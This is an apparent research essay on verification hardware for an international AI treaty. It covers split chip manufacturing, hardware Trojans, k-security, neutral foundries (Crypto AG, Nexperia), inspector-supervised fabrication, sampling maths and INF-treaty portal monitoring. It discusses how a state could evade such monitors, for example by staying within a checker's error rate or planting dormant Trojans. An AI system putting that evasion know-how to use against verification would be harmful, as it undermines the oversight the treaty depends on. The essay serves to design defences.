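Engineers could measure the error rate of a hash comparison before deployment, but this is harder for the programs that would judge whether an AI system's answers amount to a forbidden use. Cankaya would give some of that judging to other AI systems. Better chips would not solve a problem that a reader raised in the comments: a cheater could stay within those systems' normal error rate while repeated false alarms led the verifier to ignore warnings.

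### Outsiders and shared suppliers

Aarne and Petrie think that countries outside both blocs could trust the paired processors if they trusted the blocs not to collude. That trust would be hard to give, since the two leading AI powers might share an interest in holding everyone else back. A third bloc could add its own processor, but each processor adds 5% overhead, so three would bring the total to 15%. Aarne and Petrie consider the approach most feasible with two blocs.

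Two chips are also less independent if they share suppliers. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each chip. If the two chances are independent, the attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of controlling both. If both chips contain a part from the same supplier, and the attacker has a 0.1% chance of compromising that part, the risk from the shared part alone is ten times as high. Even if the two states make their chips in separate factories, they could still use the same design software, ready-made circuit blocks or transceivers.

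Cankaya therefore wants independently sourced components that share little code or architecture. There is little practical experience to draw on. Aircraft, railways and spacecraft use computers that check each other, but typically to catch accidental faults. He also cites SAFER PATH, a research design that divides work among physically different processors because any of them might contain a Trojan. Its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip, so it did not test whether using different hardware protects against Trojans.

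Two states could avoid most of the overlap in a hashing circuit because it is small enough for each to design from scratch. Avoiding overlap would be much harder for a guarantee processor made on an advanced node.

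## Splitting fabrication between factories

Two rivals could also share the work on a single chip. In split manufacturing, a transistor factory makes the transistors and perhaps the lowest layers of wiring, and a separate wiring factory adds the rest of the wiring on top. The transistor factory therefore never receives the full circuit design.

### The IARPA programme

According to *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020), researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford proposed split manufacturing to DARPA, the US defence research agency, in about 2006. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, adopted it in 2011 for its Trusted Integrated Chips programme. By then, commercial foundries, many of them foreign, made the most powerful chips, and the agency wanted to use those foundries without trusting them.

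Polla (2011), in *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*, told prospective bidders that an offshore factory would make the transistors with 15 to 25 masks and a secure American factory would add the wiring with 1 to 8 masks. The work would start at 130 nm and move towards 22 nm in the last phase.

The test chips that Perez and Pagliarini describe used older processes than that final target. One team made a small memory and a digital-to-analogue converter at 130 nm, with GlobalFoundries in Singapore as the untrusted factory and IBM's plant in Burlington, Vermont, as the trusted one. The split converter performed the same as one made entirely in Singapore, within measurement error. Another team made an FPGA at 65 nm. Across the published demonstrations, splitting caused almost no faults and reduced performance by about 5%.

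GlobalFoundries later bought the Vermont plant, which put both factories under one owner. A treaty that relied on two independent factories would have to guard against such a sale.

### The security argument

To place a useful Trojan, a saboteur has to know what the gates do (a gate is a small group of transistors that performs one logical operation). The transistor factory doesn't have the design, but this protects the chip only if the factory can't work out the missing wires from the layers it makes and nobody gives it the wiring layout. The wiring factory has the design, but IARPA trusted it, and it receives the transistors already made.

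This argument fails for a treaty chip because both sides would probably want its design published. Perez and Pagliarini write that an attacker who has the full circuit diagram "completely nullifies" the security of the split. They find such an attacker hard to imagine without a traitor in the design company, and that traitor could just as easily steal the entire layout. The treaty parties would publish the diagram deliberately, but they could withhold the layout, which shows where each gate sits on the chip.

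### Guessing the missing wires

Even a secret design may not stay secret for long. Design software places connected gates close together to save space and time, so their positions hint at the missing wires. Perez and Pagliarini collected the results of attacks that use such hints:

| Attack | Gates in test circuit | Missing wires guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between gates (2013) | 3,513 | 94% |
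| Positions and wire routes (2016) | 847,000 | 5.5% at best |
| Distance, timing and electrical limits (2018) | 3,513 | 93% |
| The same method (2018) | 94,249 | 17% |
| Machine learning (2018) | 847,000 | about 2% |
| Logic solver with a working chip to compare (2019) | 94,249 | equivalent circuit recovered |

The low figures for large circuits are less reassuring than they look, because the machine-learning attack put the right connection on its shortlist 83% of the time, which would help a patient attacker. A network tap is also closer in size to the small circuits. A later attack called UN-SPLIT, cited in *MaliGNNoma* (2024), applies graph neural networks to the problem.

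Defenders responded by moving gates, rerouting wires and adding decoys. An early defence that swapped connection points reduced the attackers' success rate on the 3,513-gate circuit only from 94% to 91%. One later method of moving gates raised their success rate on a larger circuit from 15% to 17%. *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing* (2018) proposed giving the transistor factory a deliberately wrong circuit, which the wiring factory then corrects. This cut correct guesses on the 3,513-gate circuit from 94% to zero, with a penalty of less than 10% in area, power and speed.

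*A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019) gives a mathematical proof of security for a chip that works only once the wiring factory has built in a secret key. The proof applies to the usual case, in which the transistor factory lacks the design, but a treaty chip needs a defence that works even when the attacker has it.

### Hiding one gate among several

*Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing* (Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues, 2013) defines a security criterion called k-security. It assumes that the attacker has the complete circuit diagram but must work out which gate on the wafer corresponds to which gate in the diagram. The attacker's only clues are the wires that the transistor factory makes. The designer therefore moves wires to the wiring factory until the attacker can't tell which of at least *k* gates on the wafer corresponds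 to each sensitive gate in the diagram.

Suppose one gate in a network tap signals that two hashes match, and three gates of the same type control status lights. If the transistor factory made all the wires, it could find the match gate by following the wires from the hash circuit. The designer therefore has the wiring factory make those wires and any others that distinguish the four gates. The transistor factory then cannot tell the gates apart, so *k* = 4. A saboteur there who alters one gate has a one in four chance of hitting the match gate, and altering two raises the chance to one in two.

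Altering all four is certain to work, but it takes four Trojans instead of one, which gives inspectors more to find, and a clumsy change might make the status lights malfunction. Ordinary testing will probably still miss all four if they stay dormant, so k-security makes an attack harder without ruling it out.

The guarantee also covers only one gate at a time. If a chip contains four identical blocks and an attack requires changes to ten gates in one of them, the saboteur still has to guess only once, and a correct guess compromises the whole production run.

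Position can also reveal which gate is important, if that gate sits next to the hash circuit and the other three do not. Imeson and colleagues randomise the layout to prevent this, but Perez and Pagliarini point out that Imeson's team did not test the result against an attack based on distance.

Moving wires makes them longer, which slows the chip and increases its power use. Imeson and colleagues reached *k* = 48 on a small circuit by moving every wire, which increased total wire length by 477%. Perez and Pagliarini report that Li and colleagues (2019) moved wires and also added dummy gates and wires. On a small circuit, this method needed 18% more area and 180% more wire for *k* = 15, and 58% more area and 295% more wire for *k* = 25. A hashing circuit on a mature node might tolerate this overhead, but a guarantee processor that has to keep up with an accelerator probably could not.

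Polla mentions a simpler way to hide a circuit, in which the transistor factory makes a uniform array of gates and the wiring alone determines what the chip does. The factory can't learn the circuit's purpose from the array, and inspectors can more easily spot an irregularity in a repeating pattern. Polla warns that this method significantly reduces design quality. That loss may be acceptable for a small hashing circuit, and each gate in the circuit could then be any of thousands in the array. The factory could even make the arrays before anyone had designed the wiring.

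A factory could make the chips fail without knowing the circuit, by making all the transistors wear out early. It could also easily recognise memory blocks from their regular structure, even without their upper wiring.

### Dividing the layers between rivals

Two rival states have no equivalent of IARPA's trusted wiring factory. The published scheme closest to their situation, by Yang and colleagues, assumes two untrusted factories of equal ability, according to Perez and Pagliarini. In tests on two circuits, the scheme cut correct guesses from 30–40% to 4% or less. However, it uses an unusual transistor with contacts on both sides and assumes that the factories do not know the design.

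With ordinary transistors, the two factories pose different dangers. The transistor factory can alter doping almost invisibly, but k-security makes it hard to choose where. The wiring factory knows exactly where to attack but can change only the wires, which are easier to image. It could reroute signals or connect unused gates to form a new circuit. Designers often leave spare gates on a chip for late corrections, and dummy gates added to confuse the transistor factory would give the wiring factory more gates to use. One defence is to fill the chip's empty space instead with working gates that can test whether the chip is authentic.

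A wiring factory that can also make transistors could instead throw away the wafers it receives and build the whole chip itself, including a Trojan. At mature nodes, the parties to a treaty could not assume that the wiring factory lacks this ability.

For a chip that will sit in the prover's data centre, it makes most sense for the prover to make the transistors and the verifier to add the wiring. The verifier then can't plant a fault in the transistors that disables the prover's hardware, and the prover can look for leaks by comparing the wiring of sample chips with the published diagram. The verifier relies on k-security to stop the prover from finding the gates that would let it falsify reports. If each state is both prover and verifier, half-finished wafers would travel in both directions.

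The verifier would have to prepare the wiring layout alone and keep it secret until the prover had delivered its wafers. The prover would then need to see the layout to check the verifier's work. Once it had, it would know where every gate was, so any later wafers with the same layout would no longer be protected. Even if the verifier never released the layout, the prover would have working chips, which are required for the logic-solver attack. The two states would therefore have to make all the wafers at once or pay for a new layout and new masks for each batch.

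### Moving wafers between different processes

The wiring factory has to connect its first layer to metal that another company has printed. It does so through vias, small vertical connections that must land fully on the wire below. Perez and Pagliarini give the basic condition:

width of the wire below ≥ width of the via + 2 × the required margin

If the wiring factory's smallest via is 200 nm wide and needs a 50 nm margin on each side, the transistor factory's wires must be at least 300 nm wide. Modern processes add many more rules, such as rules about the ends of wires.

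The lowest wires are nearly as fine as the transistors, so a plant adding them needs the same level of equipment as the transistor factory, as Polla notes. Splitting the chip at a higher layer is easier but hides much less. In one large circuit, a split at the eighth metal layer left 1.2% as many open connections as a split at the second. A low split also rules out many ready-made blocks. Memories typically use four or five metal layers, so designers would have to redo any memory that crossed the boundary.

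Two states with 130 nm or 65 nm plants could probably find a workable combination of processes, since the test chips used those nodes. But their engineers would have to exchange detailed manufacturing rules and combine them into one set for the designers. Perez and Pagliarini say that foundries rarely cooperate like this and doubt that split manufacturing will regain momentum unless they do. Governments could order their own foundries to cooperate, although each might hesitate to show a rival how its plant works.

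### Collusion and refusal

Splitting fabrication gives no protection if the two factories collude, because together they know as much as a single foundry would. This risk is smaller for rival governments than for a company that hires two commercial foundries, because the governments are unlikely to conspire against their own interests.

Theft is more likely. A spy in the verifier's design team could send the layout to the prover before the prover makes the transistors. Rekhi and colleagues similarly point out that someone at the design stage of a locked circuit already has the undisguised design and doesn't need an attack to recover it. The verifier might never learn of the theft and would keep trusting the chips.

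Either state can also halt production by refusing to deliver. Wafers made for one wiring layout are useless with another, so a state that has delivered its share can't simply move the work to another factory. Two things would reduce this risk: a uniform array, which can take different wiring, and a stock of finished chips built up before either data centre depends on them.

A state that wanted to stall could falsely claim that the other state's wafers had arrived faulty. *Testing integrated circuits during split fabrication* (2019), a US patent, describes a way to check such a claim. The wiring factory puts test wiring on a few sacrificial chips so that engineers can test the transistors separately from the final circuit. If both states watched the test, they could tell whether the fault was in the transistors or the wiring.

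### Stacked dies and chiplets

A coarser method has each factory make whole dies. Engineers can then stack them or place several small ones, called chiplets, side by side in one package. Imeson and colleagues use a stack in which the lower die holds the transistors and some of the wiring, and the upper die holds only wiring. *Best of Both Worlds* (2018) instead divides the circuit between two dies placed face to face and disguises the connections between them.

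Factories that make separate dies don't need closely matched processes. They only have to agree on the contacts and signals between the dies. If each die holds a complete circuit, each factory can test its own die before assembly.

Each factory would then know everything about its own die and could design a Trojan to target it precisely. The protection would have to come from the narrow connection between the dies. For example, the verifier could make the die that hashes the traffic, and the prover could make a second die that lets out only data in the agreed format. This would resemble the gateway in Cankaya's design, but the connection would be inside a sealed package. Neither side could easily monitor it there, and whoever assembled the package could swap one of the dies.

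## Fabrication in a neutral country or by an international organization

Two rivals could order their verification chips from a maker in a third country instead of dividing the work between them. That maker would have no AI programme to hide and little use for either side's secrets, so it would gain nothing directly by altering a chip. It would also lose customers if an inspector found a Trojan. States outside both blocs might prefer such a maker too, because they would no longer have to trust the two leading powers not to collude. Even Cankaya's scheme needs such a maker for the third computer in its isolated room.

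Existing proposals have neutral parties check chips. Ilhan and colleagues suggest neutral authorities that would verify manufacturing and share data in ways that protect factories' trade secrets. Aarne and Petrie suggest an international body that would oversee production, with staff from each bloc on site. Having a neutral party manufacture the chips would go further, and the best evidence on whether it would work comes from companies that had nothing to do with AI treaties.

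A neutral maker could fail because one side secretly controls it, as happened with the Swiss cipher machine maker Crypto AG. It could also fail because a government stops it from delivering, as happened with the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, based near Zug, sold encryption devices to more than 100 countries under the guise of Swiss neutrality, according to Swissinfo. The radio station 93.9 The Game names Iran, India, Pakistan, Libya, Egypt, Chile and Argentina among the buyers.

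The fullest account of the Crypto AG case comes from a Swiss parliamentary committee, whose findings a blogger translated in *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). US intelligence agencies had worked with the company's Swedish owner since the 1950s. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly took over the company. The company exported devices with deliberately weak encryption, which the agencies could break. The BND withdrew in 1993. Journalists published parts of an internal CIA history of the operation in February 2020.

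Iran had arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992. The Swiss federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but gave up without establishing who owned it.

Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG and that the exported devices were weak. It kept this from the police and the responsible minister, and collected technical details so that it could read other countries' messages itself. It later obtained lasting access to this knowledge with American consent. Only the head of the service, his successors and at most two other employees knew.

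The committee concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what the company did. It also found the cooperation lawful, because Swiss law lets a foreign agency use a Swiss company to spy on other countries if the Swiss intelligence service takes part. Two rivals that chose a Swiss factory would therefore want Switzerland to ban such cooperation for treaty chips, and would still have to trust a handful of officials to obey the ban.

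The case also weakens the argument that a manufacturer would protect its reputation for fear of losing customers. The committee observed that Switzerland's neutral image gives foreign intelligence services a reason to operate behind a Swiss company. An intelligence service that secretly owned the factory might consider the information worth far more than the business.

### Which safeguards would have exposed it

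Publishing the design would have been the most useful safeguard, because the weakness was in the encryption method. Cryptographers in the buyers' countries could have looked for it without opening a machine. The committee believed that Crypto AG never supplied weak devices to Swiss authorities, and thought it important that the authorities could inspect the devices they bought and even influence the design. It considered this possible only with domestic suppliers, but a treaty could give both sides the same rights with a foreign supplier.

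Such rights don't guarantee success. A second Swiss company sold insecure equipment to the federal government and two large corporations, and the Defence Department learned of it only between 2002 and 2008. The Swiss broadcaster SRF later identified the company as Omnisec and reported that its customers included the Swiss intelligence services.

Testing sample machines against their drawings would have found nothing wrong, because a weak machine matched its own drawings. Buyers would have needed to compare machines sold to different countries, which could have revealed that some customers were getting better encryption than others. Makers of treaty chips could prevent this trick by mixing all the finished chips together and assigning them at random, as Aarne and Petrie propose for guarantee processors.

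Employees from several countries might have noticed the weakness if they had worked on the encryption, but on the assembly line they would have built the weak machines as instructed. A multinational staff would likewise protect a treaty chip only if they had access to the steps at which someone could alter it.

If the chip's design were published, a hidden owner could not secretly weaken it, as Crypto AG's owners did, and would have to tamper with the chip in the factory instead. The Crypto AG case is therefore better evidence about owners and host governments than about fabrication.

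### What neutrality requires in a chip factory

Neutral ownership can end with a sale, a risk that the purchase of IBM's Vermont plant also showed for split fabrication. Both treaty parties would therefore want a veto over any change of owner. They would also want to know who controls the shareholders, which the Swiss police could not find out about Crypto AG.

Staff at a neutral plant may be harder to protect from recruitment by intelligence agencies than staff at a national foundry. Aarne and Petrie propose background checks for links to these agencies, but both sides would try to recruit the plant's staff, and a small country may not have enough counter-intelligence officers to stop them.

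Few factories are independent of foreign suppliers either. American companies dominate chip design software, and the US government briefly restricted its sale to China in 2025. Most lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto the wafer, come from ASML in the Netherlands or Nikon and Canon in Japan. Many foundries buy their masks from specialist companies, and Japan is a leading supplier of silicon wafers and light-sensitive coatings.

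These suppliers pose different dangers. Someone who controls the design software or the masks could insert a circuit of their choosing. A company that supplies gas or wafers could ruin a batch or refuse to deliver, but it would struggle to make a chip sign a false report. The treaty parties could therefore limit their strictest checks to the owner, the staff, the layout and the masks, and protect themselves against the other suppliers by stockpiling materials and finished chips.

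Even then, the neutral factory would cover only part of the route from design to delivery. It would make altered doping less likely, but someone else may supply circuit blocks and seal the package. Cankaya and colleagues note that an update after installation cannot repair such tampering.

### Export rules that reach third countries

The United States applies its export controls to some goods made entirely abroad. Under its foreign-direct-product rules, a foreign-made chip may need an American licence if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it was made with equipment that is itself such a product. The requirement also depends on the chip's type, destination and buyer. In 2020 the United States extended the rules to chips for the Chinese company Huawei, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

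A simple hashing chip made on a mature node would often fall outside these rules. That could change if the data centre belonged to a company that Washington had singled out, as many leading Chinese technology companies might be. A neutral plant would then need an American licence to supply one side of the treaty.

The Netherlands requires export licences for ASML's more advanced lithography equipment, mainly with China in mind. A plant making 130 nm chips can use older machines, including second-hand ones, but it still needs spare parts and repairs, which a supplier's government could withhold without having access to the chips.

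China has similar means. It controls exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths, and in October 2025 it announced that some foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths would need export licences. Soon afterwards, it suspended that plan for a year.

A treaty could exempt verification chips from all these rules, but the governments that granted the exemption could also withdraw it, most likely in the same crisis that strained the treaty.

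### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips such as transistors and diodes for cars and consumer electronics. Wingtech, a Chinese company, bought it between 2018 and 2020. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company in which they owned at least 50%. The rule covered Nexperia because Wingtech was blacklisted, according to Caixin Global's *Wingtech Demands Return of Nexperia Control After Dutch Freeze Pause* (2025).

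The Dutch government acted the next day because it feared that critical knowledge and production would leave Europe, as IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026) reported. Its order barred Nexperia and 30 related entities from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or personnel for a year, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order*. On 4 October China blocked exports of Nexperia's finished products, as Just Auto's *Dutch government lifts controls on Nexperia* notes.

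An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and gave an independent administrator control of Wingtech's votes, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention, China exports blocked* (2025). Honda had to halt production of some cars. According to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*, China lifted its export ban after the American and Chinese presidents met in late October, and the Dutch government gave up its control in November. Washington had meanwhile agreed to suspend its ownership rule for a year.

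Nexperia did not recover when the governments stepped back. Its Chinese arm complained that the Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to its factory, and headquarters complained that the Chinese arm was ignoring instructions. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation and kept its measures in place. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, there were indications that the director had changed the company's strategy under the threat of sanctions. Zhang's lawyer told the court that one plan, "Project Rainbow", had been to sell Nexperia's European factories to reduce the risk of an American blacklisting.

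By then the dispute had spread to courts in both countries. In May 2026 Wingtech sued in Dongguan, China, for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of its control over Nexperia, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. In August the Dongguan court froze about 2.14 billion yuan in assets belonging to Nexperia and a related equipment maker. The freeze included Nexperia's stakes in several Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reported that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, whom it accuses of building a rival supply chain in China.

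On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports possible fines of up to €300 million. The court-appointed officials may now look for investors to take a majority or minority stake, and Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace what it lost in China. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

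Nexperia was not neutral, since a Chinese firm owned it and the Netherlands is a close American ally. A plant with an owner from outside both blocs would avoid part of this trouble. But the dispute shows that old technology offers little protection, because Nexperia's chips are far simpler than a network tap. China could block deliveries because a late stage of production took place there, even though the company's headquarters was in Europe. A neutral maker of treaty chips would therefore need to package and test them outside both blocs too.

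The dispute shows that chip supply can be interrupted, but none of these accounts describes anyone tampering with a chip. Interruption is easier for a treaty to handle than tampering. Data centres that already had verification chips could keep running during a similar dispute, and a stock of spares would cover failures. New data centres would have to wait or open without verification.

### Candidate plants

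Several plants outside the United States and China could make a simple verification chip. The process ranges below are approximate.

| Plant | Processes | Owner | Main obstacle to neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-FAB, Kuching, Malaysia | 130–350 nm | X-FAB, a listed European company | Owner also runs a plant in Texas |
| GlobalFoundries, Singapore | 40 nm and older | US-based company with an Abu Dhabi fund as majority shareholder | Owner is an accredited Pentagon supplier |
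| ams OSRAM, Premstätten, Austria | 180–350 nm | Listed Austrian company | Country applies EU sanctions and export rules |
| GlobalFoundries, Dresden, Germany | 22–28 nm and some older | Same as in Singapore | Country belongs to NATO |

The Kuching plant looks like the best compromise for a network tap. Malaysia is a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, and the plant's 130 nm process is probably adequate for hashing. However, Washington could pressure the owner through the owner's plant in Texas. Singapore is also non-aligned, but a Chinese official would have good reason to object to a company that makes trusted chips for the US military.

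Austria's constitutional neutrality keeps it out of military alliances, but its membership of the European Union matters more here. Dresden has the most advanced processes of the four but the weakest claim to neutrality. Switzerland has some small plants running older processes, and any proposal to use them would remind people of Crypto AG.

Taiwan has the world's best foundries but does not qualify as neutral. China claims the island as its territory, and the United States arms it. Beijing would be unlikely to accept a treaty that gave a Taiwanese factory an official international role, and it could not treat a company under the Taipei government as impartial. Taiwan's foundries also follow American export rules, as TSMC did with Huawei. A blockade or war over the island would also cut off the supply of chips when each side most wanted to check on the other.

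If guarantee processors need a leading-edge node, the realistic makers are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and South Korea is an American ally. A neutral maker is therefore mainly an option for simple chips.

### An international organization as customer

An international organization could order the chips from a commercial factory and take responsibility for checking them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, works roughly this way. It buys cameras, seals and detectors from commercial suppliers, often with technical help from member states, and has specialists try to defeat the equipment before inspectors rely on it. Seals and cryptographic signatures help inspectors detect tampering on site.

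The IAEA uses these methods mainly to confirm that a reading is genuine. A treaty organization could use them for the same purpose, but it would also have to assure the prover that the device does not leak information, which would require an open design and control over outgoing data. This assurance matters because an AI company's models are worth far more to a thief than most of what a safeguards camera records.

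CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a closer example for chips. Its engineers and partner institutes design chips that survive the intense radiation inside particle detectors. Commercial foundries, at first IBM and later TSMC, have made them on nodes such as 130 nm and 65 nm. An international body can evidently design its own chips and have them made in modest numbers. But CERN has no particular reason to fear sabotage by the foundry, so its experience is little guide to whether rival states could trust chips made this way.

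### An international organization as owner

An organization that owned its factory could choose the staff, keep the masks and refuse other customers. Its founding agreement could also protect the site from searches and its assets from local courts, as host countries commonly agree to do for such bodies. These protections would have prevented much of what happened to Nexperia. They would not extend to foreign suppliers, however, and the member states could still deadlock over who should run the plant. If each bloc had a veto, either could stop production by withholding its vote.

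A conventional factory would be very expensive for the few chips that network taps require. Japan's Minimal Fab system is a possible alternative. It uses machines about 30 centimetres wide to process half-inch wafers one at a time, in sealed containers that remove the need for a large clean room. It can also write patterns directly onto the wafer without a mask set, which would remove the risk of tampering at a mask shop. Each bloc could keep an identical production line at home to study how someone might cheat with it.

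Its circuits are too coarse for a fast network tap, since their smallest features measure around a micrometre (1,000 nm). SHA-256, a standard hash function, processes 512 bits in 64 steps. If a circuit completes one step per clock cycle at 30 MHz, a plausible speed for such an old process, its throughput is

30 million × 512 ÷ 64 = 240 million bits per second

A 100-gigabit link would need more than 400 copies of that circuit. At roughly 20,000 gates each, they would cover about twenty times the area of the half-inch wafer. With a 130 nm circuit running ten times as fast, the link would need only about 40 copies, which would fit in a few square millimetres. The Minimal Fab could still make slower parts, such as a circuit that alerts the verifier when a hash is missing.

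## Production supervised by inspectors from both sides

Two rival states could also have an existing company make the chips, even one based in one of the two countries, and both send inspectors to monitor production. Neither government would have to trust the factory's staff, provided that its inspectors could check every step at which someone might alter a chip.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates physical inspection of chip factories as highly feasible within a year, using inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and stock audits. The rating covers aims such as checking how many chips a factory can make and whether it is making any without permission. Making sure that nobody has changed a few transistors is much harder. Aarne and Petrie have the most detailed plan for doing so.

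### The FlexHEG plan

The plan is for guarantee processors, but most of it would also suit a network tap. An international body, the main member states or both would supervise production as follows:

1. The factory's machines make only the agreed design. To make anything else, each machine needs authorisation from a representative of the international body.
2. Each major bloc keeps someone on site at all times, for example one person each. Cameras record the work, and strict controls limit who may enter.
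3. Every chip goes through automated tests. Someone other than the manufacturer runs them, ideally the international body, several member states or both.
4. Each production line sends its chips to test sites chosen at random.
5. Chips travel between sites in secure packaging that shows any tampering.
6. A laboratory takes about one in 1,000 finished devices. It feeds them unexpected inputs, tries to break into them to see whether they disable themselves, and images at least some of the chips in great detail.
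7. Authorised teams, including intelligence agencies, regularly try to defeat the process and earn a reward if they succeed.

Aarne and Petrie would publish the whole procedure. They see little value in secrecy because the participating states are the most dangerous attackers and would know the procedure anyway.

They believe these layers would make it extremely difficult to sabotage even a small number of chips. They say a saboteur would have to corrupt several machines unnoticed, alter particular batches, rig the random routing to send those batches to a corrupt test site, and then hope the laboratory missed them. But a dormant Trojan would probably pass the tests at an honest site too, so the saboteur would not need to rig the routing. The plan therefore depends mainly on supervision inside the factory and on the final examination.

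Supervision inside the factory is the less developed of the two. Aarne and Petrie don't explain how to lock a machine to one design. A lithography machine could check the label on a mask, for instance, but a correct label doesn't prove the pattern is correct. A wafer also goes through hundreds of steps over several weeks, far more than one person from each bloc could watch.

### How many devices to examine

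At the proposed sampling rate, the laboratory has a 63% chance of drawing at least one of 1,000 altered devices. The formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the share of devices examined and *n* is the number altered. In a footnote, Aarne and Petrie mislabel this formula as the chance of drawing none, which is 37%.

The laboratory may also draw an altered chip and fail to notice the change. If it recognises an altered chip with probability *d*, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. The table gives the share of devices that the laboratory must examine for a 95% chance of detection.

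| Altered devices | If the laboratory never misses a change | If it misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.60% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.06% |

Sampling works well against a saboteur who needs thousands of altered chips, but badly against one who needs only ten. Delayering destroys the chip, so testing a 26% sample would destroy about a quarter of production. If the laboratory had only a one-in-ten chance of recognising each altered chip, delayering every chip would still give it only a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten.

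The formula also treats each examination as an independent chance to find the change. If the laboratory's microscope cannot show altered doping, the laboratory will miss the change however many chips it examines.

The authorised attacks in the FlexHEG plan could help measure *d*. If a team secretly added 20 altered chips to the sample and the laboratory identified 15, the two states could estimate *d* at roughly 75% for that kind of change. They would learn nothing about alterations the team had not thought of.

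A chip's design can make some changes easier to detect. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small circuits in each AI chip, each of which stops part of the chip from working without a valid licence. He also recommends taking apart and imaging a statistical sample of the chips. To free a chip from control, a saboteur would have to disable most of those circuits, and the laboratory would need to spot only one of the changes. The design does not make it easier to detect a single added circuit that leaks data.

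Assigning finished devices to customers at random forces some saboteurs to alter more of them. If the target is one data centre that receives 5% of all devices, a saboteur needs 59 altered devices for a 95% chance that at least one arrives there. A sample of one in 1,000 devices would still have only about a 6% chance of including any of the 59. A state that wanted to spy on any of its rival's data centres would need fewer altered devices. If the rival received half of all devices, five altered ones would give a 97% chance of reaching it.

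### Alterations in the masks

An alteration is much easier to find if it is in the masks, because the factory then prints it on every chip. If the laboratory examines *k* chips, its chance of finding the change is 1 − (1 − *d*)ᵏ, where *d* is its chance of finding it in a single altered chip. A laboratory that never misses the change needs only one chip, while one that misses it half the time needs five for a 97% chance, however many chips the factory has made.

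Small chips are harder to check because a mask usually carries several copies side by side, and a saboteur might alter only one. If the mask holds 20 copies, one chip in 20 is bad, and even a perfect laboratory needs to examine 59 chips for a 95% chance of finding a bad one. That is still a small number for a large production run.

A careful saboteur would instead use a false mask on a single wafer and then put the real mask back. A wafer 200 mm across holds about 1,100 chips that are 5 mm square. If every chip on one wafer were bad, a random sample of one in 1,000 chips would have only a 67% chance of including any of them. Taking one chip from each wafer would cost about the same and would always include a bad one.

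The two states need to examine only a small sample of chips if they know that every wafer was printed with the same masks. Inspectors in the factory would have to confirm this, and the closest precedent for stationing them there is in missile production.

### Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of roughly 500 to 5,500 km. It also allowed each country to station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants. The first teams travelled to the plants on 2 July 1988, a month after the treaty took effect, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Americans went to an assembly plant in Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals region, and the Soviets to a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah.

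Inspectors watched both plants day and night for almost 13 years. *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, gives the end date as 31 May 2001. Each mission still had 30 people at the last rotation, according to Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty*.

The inspectors patrolled the fence and checked what came out of the gates, but they could not enter the plants. The Votkinsk plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage, canister and railcar. The second stage measured 2.87 m on the SS-20 and 3.07 m on the SS-25. The Americans measured railcars and canisters from the outside, and eight times a year they could have a canister opened.

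The Federation of American Scientists reports that 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week at Magna. The Soviet inspectors measured large cargo with a tape and a fixed rod to check whether it exceeded 3.68 m in length and 1.02 m in diameter, the size of the first stage of an American Pershing II missile.

The Americans also wanted to X-ray each missile inside its canister with a machine called CargoScan, which would measure the second stage. The treaty allowed such a machine, but the two governments did not sign detailed rules for it until December 1989. The Americans declared the machine ready in early 1990. Soviet officials objected to the operating procedures, the storage of the images on magnetic tape and the X-ray safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported that the Soviets wanted to make sure the machine showed only the missile's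 dimensions. A prover would similarly worry that a verification chip might reveal more than it was meant to.

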